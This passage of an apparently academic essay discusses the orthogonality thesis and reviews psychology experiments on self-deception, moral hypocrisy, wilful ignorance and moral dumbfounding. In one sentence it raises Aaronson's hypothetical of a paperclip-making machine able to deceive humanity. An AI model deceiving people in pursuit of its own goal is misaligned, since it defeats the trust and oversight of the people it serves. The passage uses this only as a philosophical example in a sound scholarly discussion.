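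Legal reforms that seem to result from moral argument can have other causes. Singer cites a French rule under which the state confiscated the property of foreigners who died. The National Assembly abolished it in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code later limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries treated the French equally well, and France dropped that condition in 1819. These changes fit an expanding circle of concern, but lawmakers may also have wanted to attract foreign investment.

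### Education and moral improvement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the rationalist picture to object to the orthogonality thesis. The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes his remark that people who accept the thesis in practice "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". His target is close to the tendency reading, under which it is hard to see why education should improve anyone's goals. He adds that a paperclip-making machine able to deceive humanity would have mastered moral philosophy but never used it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

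A reader gave a good reply in a comment on the essay. Knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral ones. A child who learns how much stealing hurts the victim may stop because she never wanted to hurt anyone, while a psychopath could learn the same fact and go on stealing. So education can improve most people even if intelligence does not improve the goals of minds in general. The same may be true of the reflective people Müller and Cannon appeal to.

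A rationalist could answer that education does more than teach facts. A student may realize that she has no good reason to ignore the suffering of people she never cared about, and be troubled by that. Singer attributes this discomfort to the capacity to reason, so other reasoning minds might feel it too. But it could come from growing up among people who expect justifications, in which case a mind with a different history might never feel it. Even a mind capable of this discomfort would feel it only if two of its commitments conflicted, and a machine that wanted only paperclips and accepted no principle that counted against making them would have no such conflict.

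## Do self-interested motives produce the beliefs that serve them?

Trivers, Haidt and Mercier all expect people to believe what suits them, though for different reasons. Experimenters test whether a motive produces such beliefs by giving everyone the same information and choosing at random who stands to gain.

Trivers's theory, that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, prompted many of these experiments. It combines three claims that need different evidence: that motives bias beliefs, that the biased beliefs make people more persuasive, and that the bias evolved for that purpose.

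### An intelligence test with an audience

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles and divided them into anonymous groups of four. The researchers told half of the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing an interviewer, face to face, that they were among the best two in their group. The others heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to be in the top two.

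The researchers paid people in a way that rewarded honest answers. A participant stated the probability that she was in the top two, such as 70 percent, and the computer drew a percentage at random. If the draw was higher than her answer, she got a lottery ticket with that chance of winning €3. If it was lower, she won the €3 only if she was in the top two. Someone who thinks her chance is 50 percent would hurt her odds by saying 70, because a draw of 60 would leave her with a 50 percent bet on herself instead of the 60 percent ticket an honest answer would have got her.

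People who expected to be interviewed put their chances at 62.0 percent on average, compared with 57.8 percent for the others. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance without one participant in the comparison group who answered 5 percent. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new people and found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 percent. In the two samples combined, the prospect of an interview raised confidence by about 6 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

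Exactly half of the participants were in the top two of their group, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 percent. In the first experiment, people who knew nothing about the interviews already overrated themselves by about 8 points, roughly twice what the prospect of an interview added. Persuasion therefore seems to explain only part of people's overconfidence. *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information* suggests that another source is the pleasure of thinking well of oneself. People in that study gave good news about their performance more weight than bad news when they thought the task mattered to their self-image.

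The payments may also be a weaker incentive for honesty than they appear. An honest answer gives a person the best odds of winning the prize, but overstating her chance by a fraction *d* lowers her odds of winning the prize by only about *d*²/2. With a €3 prize, overstating it by 4.2 points costs her about a quarter of a cent on average. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* also reports that people like bets that pay if they do well and dislike bets that pay if they do badly, which may inflate their answers. But this should affect both groups, so it more easily explains why everyone seemed overconfident than why the future interviewees seemed more overconfident.

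### Choosing what to find out

The interview experiment shows that a motive changed people's beliefs, but not how. *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) looked at how people gather information when they have someone to persuade. According to Scientific American, the researchers asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark and offered a bonus for effective speeches. They told some participants to make Mark likable and others to make him unlikable, and let the rest give their own impression.

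The participants first watched a series of short videos about Mark and could stop at any break. In one version, Mark returns a wallet and recycles, and later punches a friend and catcalls. The other version shows the bad behavior first. People who had to present Mark as likable stopped sooner when the good deeds came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing.

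Stopping early doesn't have to be self-deceptive. Someone who has to praise Mark may stop when she has enough material. Her mistake is judging him from the videos she saw without allowing for the ones she skipped. The speeches may also have been more convincing because the writers knew fewer awkward facts, rather than because they believed what they wrote.

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) studied how people investigate their own performance. In an online experiment, 600 Americans took a general-knowledge test. Half of them then wrote an essay to convince strangers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their scores, with a reward for accuracy. The other half did these two tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew what the second task was until they had finished the first.

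People who wrote the essay first believed they had answered about 23.2 questions correctly, compared with 22.5 for the others, although the two groups did equally well. They also believed they had beaten more of the other participants. But both groups slightly underestimated their scores, so writing the essay first made their score estimates more accurate, which shows that a motive to think well of oneself can offset another error.

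Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those preparing an essay saw that they had got about 80 percent right, compared with 67 percent for those preparing an estimate. Online, though, the essay writers chose a fairly representative set of questions, while the estimators chose unusually hard ones, which makes sense for people who want to be accurate, since they learn little by checking answers they are already sure of. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this version with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did choose questions that made their results look better. Their feedback was about 12 points better than their actual results. They also overestimated their scores, while the estimators underestimated theirs.

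The essay writers stated their beliefs after writing their essays, so they may have persuaded themselves to give higher estimates as they wrote. That would not show that people adopt a belief beforehand in order to argue better. The interview experiment gives stronger evidence on this point because people stated their beliefs before they met anyone.

### Debaters on a randomly chosen side

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions because laboratory participants have little experience of persuading people for small prizes. Most of the debaters were students with years of practice. The organizers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and give them 15 minutes to prepare.

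Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual claims were to be true. For the motion on free movement, one claim concerned how many British people thought that the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, so that their confidence in the arguments could be separated from their confidence in themselves.

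After preparing for 15 minutes, people on opposite sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought facts favouring the motion were to be true, and by 5.9 points in how likely they thought the motion's supporters were to win elsewhere. They had not differed on the facts before they knew the motion. Increasing the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to either gap, which is some reassurance that the interview experiment's result did not depend on its tiny penalties. Compared with adjudicators who answered the same questions, the debaters lost about €2 per question through inaccuracy when the prize was €50.

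After an hour of debate, the two sides' factual beliefs still differed by 5.1 points, even though each side had heard the other's case and could now list more arguments for it. About 80 percent of that gap remained when the researchers asked again on the second day of the online tournaments.

Schwardmann and colleagues also measured something closer to values by having debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Before the debate, their assigned side had no clear effect on their donations. Afterwards, the two sides differed by a fifth of a step on a nine-step scale, a small but statistically significant difference. Arguing for a position changed what debaters thought was true more than what they were willing to support.

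The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Part of the difference may come from journals' preference for striking results, or from the topics that laboratory researchers choose. In one of those earlier studies, by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. The pairs disagreed more about what was fair if they learned which side they were on before reading the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the study and found the same pattern, but the effects were about half as large on average.

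Some studies have not found the bias. *The ego is no fool* (Burro and Castagnetti, 2024) reports no motivated belief formation in strategic interactions. The experiments together give good evidence that a motive to persuade can bias people's beliefs, but the bias is modest and doesn't appear in every setting.

### Whether believing it helps

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele used chance to make some contestants more confident. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns. The urn for people in the top two held 15 black balls out of 20, and the urn for everyone else held five. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but each contestant had a one-in-four chance of seeing a misleading colour. The researchers could isolate the effect of confidence by comparing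 people who had done equally well but seen different colours.

Each contestant told each interviewer, in a single sentence, his or her chance of being in the top two. The interviewers then made their own estimates, with a prize for accuracy. A black ball raised those estimates by 5.7 points. Each extra point of private confidence added about 0.32 of a point to the interviewer's estimate, and still about 0.29 after allowing for the number the contestant had stated. Something in the contestants' faces or voices seems to have helped persuade the interviewers, as Trivers would expect. But contestants chose the numbers they stated, so the 0.29 figure is less secure than the comparison between black and red balls.

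The benefit from self-deception would be small, though it could still matter in a close contest. If the prospect of an interview raises someone's confidence by 4.2 points, and each of those points raises the interviewer's estimate of her by 0.32, she gains about 1.3 points in that estimate.

Trivers's theory also implies that sincere confidence should help most against people who are good at detecting lies. In a third of the sessions, interviewers took a three-minute tutorial on the signs of lying. Confidence did not help contestants who met these interviewers, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But by chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the misleading colour, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, and the prediction still needs a proper test.

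Soldà and colleagues found that people who estimated their own scores higher were better at convincing readers. The effect was significant in the laboratory and in the combined data, but not online. Their method assumes that writing the essay first affected readers only by making the writers more confident, an assumption they call restrictive. People who were thinking only about persuasion might have written better essays whatever they believed.

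Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they had to argue got higher scores, so conviction seems to help. But debaters with more past tournament success shifted their factual beliefs only about half as much as the others. They may have had other skills that made up for this, but they show that people can argue very well without believing much of what they say.

Scientific American describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, though not better at sport, but overrating their intelligence did not make boys more popular. This fits the idea that overconfidence brings social rewards, but the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so some other trait may have made the same boys both overconfident and popular.

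### What would show that the bias evolved to persuade

None of these experiments shows that natural selection favoured self-deception because it helps people persuade others. People could have learned the habit from experience, for example by finding that confidence helps in job interviews. The bias could also be a by-product of preparing a case, since people who collect arguments for one side may then judge the question by whatever arguments come to mind.

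Some of the debate results fit the by-product explanation rather well. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly by putting more effort into arguments for their own side. The debaters also still held most of their new factual beliefs the next day, when accurate answers would have earned them money. If self-deception were designed for persuasion, it should let people recover the truth once the audience has gone, because from then on the false belief can only harm them.

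Another difficulty is that writers in the essay experiments became overconfident even though they had no nervousness to hide, since readers could not see them. Believing what they wrote might still have spared them the effort of keeping two stories in mind. Or they might have inherited a habit that evolved for talking face to face and persists in writing.

A better test would have everyone prepare the same pitch for the same possible reward, but vary the audience they expect. Some would expect to deliver it to an interviewer who is skilled at spotting lies and can question them, and others to send it to a stranger by computer. If self-deception evolved to hide the signs of lying, people who expect the skilled interviewer should become more overconfident than the others. If it is a by-product of preparation, the two groups should be about equally overconfident. Schwardmann and van der Weele's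 tutorial could not test this because the contestants did not know about it.

After the interview, the researchers could offer a large reward for accuracy and see whether participants' beliefs become accurate again. To tell an evolved tendency from a learned one, they would also have to look for the same pattern in young children and in societies where people rarely have to impress strangers. If the bias varied with the audience's skill, faded afterwards and appeared in all these groups, it would be hard to explain as anything but an adaptation. Trivers's explanation would be much less convincing if the bias depended only on the amount of preparation.

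### A coin toss that people can overrule

People can also want a convenient belief because it lets them think well of themselves while taking more than their share. Moral hypocrisy is wanting to appear moral, to others or oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied it in a series of experiments starting in 1997.

Researchers asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and the other to another participant. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers told the students that the other participant, who did not exist, would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. Most students gave themselves the better task, though very few later said this was the most moral thing to do.

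In later versions, the instructions said that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and the researchers provided a coin. About half of the students flipped it in private. Batson and Thompson's (2001) review of these studies reported that 85 to 90 percent of them ended up with the better task. A fair coin would have given it to only half, so roughly 70 to 80 percent of those who lost the toss must have taken the better task anyway. The students who flipped the coin and took the better task still thought they had behaved more morally than those who took it without flipping.

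Batson and colleagues (1999) labelled the sides of the coin so that students could not decide what heads meant after seeing it land. The results hardly changed, so that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. When students sat in front of a mirror, however, those who flipped the coin split evenly between the two tasks. Batson took this to mean that people usually avoid comparing their conduct with their standards, and that the mirror made the comparison harder to avoid. The groups were small, so the mirror result needs more support than the basic finding.

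A student who overruled the toss of a labelled coin must have known the result, so if she deceived herself, it was about how fair she had been. She may instead have known she had been unfair and given herself a good rating to impress the experimenter. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) also found hypocrisy in a game about dividing money, where people behaved less fairly when their choices affected their earnings than when the choices were hypothetical.

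Most people are less willing to cheat than Batson's figures suggest. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately observed a random outcome, such as a coin toss or die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. But these participants had to lie to gain more, whereas Batson's students could assign the tasks as they liked and treat the coin as a suggestion. People may be more willing to ignore a fair procedure than to lie about its result.

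### Choosing not to know

People can avoid learning that a choice is unfair, as well as excuse it afterwards. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this by having people choose between two options. Option A gave the chooser $6 and another person $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see both people's payments, 74 percent chose B.

Other participants saw only their own payments. They knew that the other person's payments were equally likely to be as above or reversed, with A giving the other person $5 and B giving $1. They could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Almost half didn't click. Among people for whom A was the unfair option, only about 38 percent now chose B.

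Choosing A without looking is no worse for the other person on average than choosing B without looking, because either option gives them an average of $3. Not looking is what makes the choice unfair. Someone who looks and always picks the option that gives the other person $5 raises that person's average from $3 to $5, and still earns $5.50 on average instead of $6. People who do not look can truthfully say they did not know they were hurting anyone.

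Later studies have repeated this many times. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 56 comparisons involving 6,531 people and found that 40 percent avoided information about how their choices affected others. Letting people remain ignorant reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. If the whole reduction came from the people who avoided the information, about 39 percent of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have been generous had they known. Many of the rest would presumably have been selfish anyway.

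People may fail to look at the information for reasons unrelated to their self-image, such as being in a hurry, being uninterested, or not seeing why the button matters. Exley and Kessler tested this with more than 6,000 people by adding conditions in which ignorance could not serve as an excuse. Many people still avoided the information. Exley and Kessler concluded that concern for one's image contributes to wilful ignorance, but much less than researchers might have expected. The behaviour replicates well, but researchers still partly disagree about the motive.

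Wilful ignorance fits Ruth, the hospital administrator who does not ring her father's doctor. But she comes to believe that her father is well, whereas people in these experiments keep an accurate belief about the odds. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* tested whether people go further and invent bad intentions for those they harm. In its game, a player could take money from an opponent to stop him from doing harm later. Wanting the money gave a player a reason to think badly of the opponent, but players' beliefs were no more negative than those of neutral observers.

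An earlier study by Di Tella and colleagues (2015) had seemed to show such convenient cynicism. People who gained more from being cynical thought less well of others than people who gained less, both in that study's data and in a new experiment that repeated it. But they were no more cynical than neutral observers. As with the underestimated test scores, comparing two groups with different motives shows that a motive had an effect, but not which group was further from the truth.

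### Hypocrisy under mental load

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2008) asked whether people have to think to excuse themselves. Participants could give themselves a short, easy task and someone else a long, tedious one, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. Nearly all of those who had the choice took the easy task, then rated how fairly they had acted. Other participants watched a stranger make the same selfish choice and rated how fairly the stranger had acted.

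People who made a selfish choice rated it as fairer than other people rated a stranger's selfish choice. But when they had to remember a string of digits while answering, they judged themselves as harshly as others judged the stranger. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people immediately react negatively to their own unfairness, then use deliberate thought to explain it away.

If this result is right, it is evidence against the view that thinking makes people more impartial. The participants applied the same standard to everyone when they had little capacity to think, and favoured themselves when they had more. But the study was small, and its result depends on a difference between differences, which small samples measure poorly. It needs a large direct replication before it can count as strong evidence.

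Studies of cheating offer only mixed support. Van 't Veer and colleagues (2014) had 173 people report die rolls in private, and found signs of cheating among those with a light mental load but not among those with a heavy one. Shalvi and colleagues (2012), however, had reported that people cheat more when they have to answer quickly. Two later replications, with 428 and 297 participants, found no such effect. These studies measured lying for money, and excusing an unfair act may take more thought than committing one.

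Even if the result holds up, the mental load changed only what people thought of their choice, because they took the easy task before they had to remember the digits. Those who judged themselves harshly had been just as selfish as those who made excuses, so the study cannot show whether they would have chosen differently if they had seen their own unfairness honestly.

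## Do moral reasons come before or after the moral verdict?

Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants had taken the easy task for themselves, so they had something to excuse. Haidt's claim that moral verdicts usually come before reasons also covers people who are judging strangers and have nothing to gain. The experiments on motivated reasoning support this claim only indirectly, because the vast majority of them, according to *Moral judgment as information processing*, concern people's judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are.

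### Stories without an obvious victim

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) tested the claim more directly in *Moral dumbfounding* by interviewing about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story they used, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats flesh from a donated body. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody would come to harm. For comparison, they included a dilemma about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife, because they expected students to weigh reasons on both sides of it.

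*The causal cognition of wrong doing* says the students were also asked to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and to sign a paper giving the experimenter their soul after death.

The interviewer then argued against whatever the students said. If they mentioned inbreeding, he pointed out that contraception had ruled it out. If they thought the siblings would suffer emotionally, he pointed out that in the story they didn't. He also argued that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent by the end. Many of the rest eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong", and the researchers called these students morally dumbfounded.

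The remaining 68 percent include everyone who kept the verdict, whether or not they still had a reason for it, so the figure is not the rate of dumbfounding, although it is sometimes taken as that. The sample was so small that the 12-point change represents about four people. The study influenced moral psychology for two decades but never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Whether people believed the stories

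Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students had reasons all along, because they did not believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences.

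In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had done, and told them it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would. Twenty-one students disapproved of the act, and none of those who heard the rebuttal changed their minds. The average number of harm-based reasons they chose from a list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the siblings and those close to them would escape bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most students said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

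Some students had even dropped reasons that the rebuttal did not address. A person can condemn drunk driving even if the driver gets home safely, because it could have killed someone. Students had similarly objected that Julie and Mark could have been hurt, and the fact that they weren't does not answer that objection. The cockroach task doesn't need a hidden moral explanation either, because someone who expects the juice to be revolting has a good reason not to drink it.

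For their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester to find people who really had no reason to condemn the siblings. To qualify, a student had to believe that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen met both conditions, but four of them had still said that the act was not OK. When the researchers interviewed these four, one withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only meant to report what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded student, so the researchers put the rate at one in 53.

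Dividing by 53 understates how common dumbfounding was, because most of those students approved of the act or had a reason to condemn it. Of the 14 who could have qualified as dumbfounded, four (29 percent) initially condemned the act. But with so few people, neither figure is a good estimate of how common dumbfounding is.

A harder problem is that the belief in harm may have come after the verdict. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) found that people quickly infer harm where they see a wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have doubted the happy ending because they already condemned the act, but reply that a sincere belief in harm is still a reason, wherever it came from. This reply makes the students look less irrational, but it doesn't establish that the reason came first. In their third study, Royzman and colleagues asked for verdicts four weeks before they asked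 about harm, so the students had plenty of time to bring their beliefs into line with their verdicts.

### Asking people to state a reason themselves

Dumbfounding persists when people answer questions on a screen, which suggests that pressure from an interviewer is not its only cause. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) tried both methods in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*. In interviews about four stories, participants admitted to having no reason at a rate of 17 percent and made bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" at a rate of 9 percent. In a computer version, 20 percent of a college sample and 16 percent of an online sample admitted to having no reason. Those figures rise to 32 and 24 percent when people who typed a bare declaration are included.

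In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, the same group (McHugh, McGann and colleagues) then examined Royzman's objection in a study of 110 people, again using the story of Julie and Mark. About 79 percent of participants condemned the act at first, and 78 percent still did after reading counterarguments. Twenty people, or 18 percent, chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When the researchers applied Royzman's test and left out everyone who endorsed a relevant reason, only 14 participants remained, and none was dumbfounded.

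But agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the verdict. McHugh and colleagues give the example of Pat, who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat agrees that this is a good reason to stay away, but he had already decided without it. Similarly, 12 of the 22 participants who saw nothing wrong in what the siblings did endorsed at least one of the reasons that were supposed to explain why others condemned it.

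McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words just after reading the story. Of the 52 participants who remained, eight (15 percent) were dumbfounded. In a further study, they also checked whether people applied their concern about harm consistently in other situations. Few did, and some dumbfounding remained.

These figures also give Royzman some support. Twenty people said they could not think of a reason, but only eight of them still counted as dumbfounded under the stricter rule. The other 12 must have given a reason in their own words a few minutes earlier and endorsed it. So people who say they can't think of a reason have often just given one, though some of those reasons may have been only "because it's incest", which the researchers counted as an appeal to a rule. Dumbfounding seems to be real, but most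 people don't respond that way, even to a story designed to produce it. After all the counterarguments, 68 of the 110 participants, or 62 percent, still said they had a valid reason.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Dumbfounded people keep a verdict after losing their reasons for it. People can also find reasons for a verdict that was never theirs. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed this by extending choice blindness to moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

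The first page of the questionnaire had a lightly glued slip of paper on it. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reworded statements underneath. A person who had agreed that the state should be *forbidden* to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be *permitted* to. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

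Participants caught slightly fewer than half of the reversals, and 69 percent of them missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers then read transcripts of what participants had argued. All three agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original answer at least once.

These people's explanations supported the opposite of their original answers, so they cannot have been the reasons for those answers. It is less clear whether the participants had firm views to begin with. The answers whose reversal they missed were not especially lukewarm, averaging 2.8 or 7.2 on the nine-point scale, and people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. But they were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed, and politically active people were better at spotting reversed answers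 on current issues than on abstract principles. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing reversals.

A rating of 8 can also come from someone who has thought about a question for ten seconds. Many participants probably knew good arguments on both sides of the surveillance debate and could explain either answer. To distinguish weak views from rationalization, researchers could ask people the same questions several times over a few months and reverse only the answers that had stayed the same. If people still defended the opposite view, it would be hard to argue that they had no settled opinion.

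Hall and colleagues noted that their result is also a problem for Haidt. It supports his claim that people readily construct reasons after the fact. But if a gut feeling had produced the original verdict, the reversed one should have felt wrong, and for many people it evidently did not. People seem to have worked out what they thought on these questions partly from what they believed they had already said.

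Reasons invented in this way, after a verdict, can affect later verdicts. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed people's answers to political questions and asked them to rate the same issues again a week later. Their opinions had moved towards the reversed answers, and considerably further if they had given arguments for those answers.

### A strong argument and two minutes to think

The experiments so far leave open whether a good argument can change a firm moral verdict. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this with the story of Julie and Mark. Some participants read a strong argument in the siblings' defence, that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so the disgust is a poor guide when contraception rules children out. Others read a weak argument, that when siblings make love there is more love in the world. Some could answer immediately, while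 others had to think for two minutes first.

The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only if they had two minutes to think. We would expect this if people weigh reasons before reaching a verdict. Haidt's model allows arguments to persuade by triggering a new intuition, but a sudden intuition should not need two minutes to arrive.

The result did not replicate. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replication attempts with Czech students, both much larger than the original study. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a detectable difference. Among 717, the strong argument did slightly better than the weak one, but time to reflect did not increase its advantage. The original effect may depend on something about the participants or setting. Until someone shows what that is, the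 experiment is poor evidence that reflection changes moral verdicts.

The same 2012 paper also found that, after solving puzzles with tempting wrong answers, people were more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater benefit. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper's work, at least one of which concerned these puzzles. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) found a link between how reflective people are and whether they treat incest as a moral matter. Political views, age and education did not fully explain the link. But reflective people may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, so the link does not show that reflection changed anyone's verdict.

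More recent work gives reasons a modest role. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people pay more attention to moral norms, but no more attention to consequences. Reasons did affect the verdict in those experiments, but reasons that come before a verdict can still serve to justify it. People may have been looking for an answer they could defend, and "it's against the rules" is easy to say.

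### Quick verdicts and missing reasons

Another way to test whether a verdict depends on reasoning is to make reasoning harder. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, found that people can become less likely to give reasons while doing a second mental task. Haidt and Björklund (2008) had reported that such a task increased dumbfounding without changing people's verdicts. If people had to reason their way to condemning Julie and Mark, the extra task should have made some of them condemn the siblings less.

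This is fairly good evidence that the verdict does not depend on reasoning at that moment, but it may depend on much earlier reasoning. Suppose an accountant asks Ruth, the hospital administrator, to backdate a safety report, and she refuses at once. Twenty years ago, as a young administrator, she thought carefully about why hospitals need honest records, and she has since forgotten most of the argument. If the accountant presses her, she may be slow to explain herself and give poor reasons. Her verdict came before her reasons that day, but it still depends on her earlier thinking. Railton's learned intuitions are similar, but they come from experience and need not involve any argument.

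People may also have reasons that an interviewer's question does not bring out. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying a judgment of a person's character than when justifying a judgment of a harmless but offensive act. Someone who cannot say what was wrong with eating part of a corpse may have no trouble saying what she suspects about a person who would do it. People may also state a rule without giving their reason for accepting it. Some of the students in Royzman's third study thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if it hurts nobody. When the researchers asked them why, about 71 percent of the answers appealed to bad consequences for people in general. A student who says only "it's incest" may be relying on a rule that she accepts because she thinks it prevents harm.

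But a person can also be dumbfounded because she never had a reason. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people learn that taboo acts are wrong mainly from seeing others express disgust and change the subject. They often practice condemning these acts but almost never have to explain why. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, give the example of a Scottish Parliament committee that took less than a minute in 2016 to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. The committee's members may have had good reasons, but they didn't have to state them.

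People in an interview may condemn an act immediately, struggle to say why, and refuse to change their minds. An interviewer cannot tell from their answers whether they reasoned about the act earlier, are relying on an unstated reason, or learned the verdict without any reason.

### An experiment with an invented taboo

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to control how people learn a moral rule. They could use a computer game set on an imaginary island where drawing water from a certain well at night is wrong. One group of players would work out that drawing water at night leaves families downhill without any. The other group would learn only that the islanders consider this disgraceful. Both groups would practise until they condemned the act without hesitation.

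A month later, a new spring would appear on the island. Players would draw water at night themselves and see that the families' supply no longer fell. To make sure players believed this, and to avoid the doubts Royzman found about Julie and Mark, the researchers could pay them for correctly predicting the water level. The researchers would then ask whether drawing water at night was still wrong, and only afterwards ask why. Some players would have to remember a string of digits while giving their verdict.

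If the first group's verdicts still depended on their earlier reasoning, that group should now condemn the act much less, even if they could no longer explain what had been wrong with it. Players who had learned only that the act was disgraceful should go on condemning it. If they also condemned it less, they had probably assumed some harm that nobody mentioned. If both groups condemned it as much as before and came up with new objections, their verdicts would have become independent of the original reasons, however they began. The string of digits would show whether players had to think at the time to change their verdict.

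Even players who changed their verdict might have cared about the families just as much throughout, so the experiment would not show whether reasoning can change final goals.

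## Are better reasoners more biased or less?

The tendency reading of the orthogonality thesis is about what happens as intelligence increases, so showing that people in general are biased does little to test it. Researchers have to compare people of different ability.

Suppose researchers give people data to interpret, and measure bias by how much more often people find the right answer when it is one they would like than when it isn't. The invented figures below show three ways better reasoners could differ from weaker ones.

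| | Right when the answer is welcome | Right when it is unwelcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reasoners | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Better reasoners, if ability amplifies bias | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| Better reasoners, if ability leaves bias unchanged | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Better reasoners, if ability reduces bias | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

The better reasoners are more accurate in every case, so it isn't enough to know that clever people are usually right.

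If ability amplifies bias, people use most of their extra skill to defend what they already favour. This result would support the tendency reading most, because intelligence would keep people close to where they started. If ability leaves bias unchanged, being cleverer would help Ruth, the hospital administrator, understand the reports on home care, but she would still favour the reassuring ones as much as anyone else, so her intelligence would not affect how close she stayed to her starting point. If ability reduces bias, being cleverer would make her more likely to see how her father is doing. That would count against the tendency reading only if seeing the truth also changed what she wanted for its own sake.

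### A skin cream and a gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability amplifies bias comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional experiment and asked what the results meant. One version was about a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
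| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

It is tempting to look only at the top row. Far more users got better than got worse, so the cream seems to work. But rashes often clear up without treatment, so the users have to be compared with the others. It is also tempting to look only at the left column, where 223 is more than 107. But there were more than twice as many users as non-users. The correct method is to compare the share of each group that got better:

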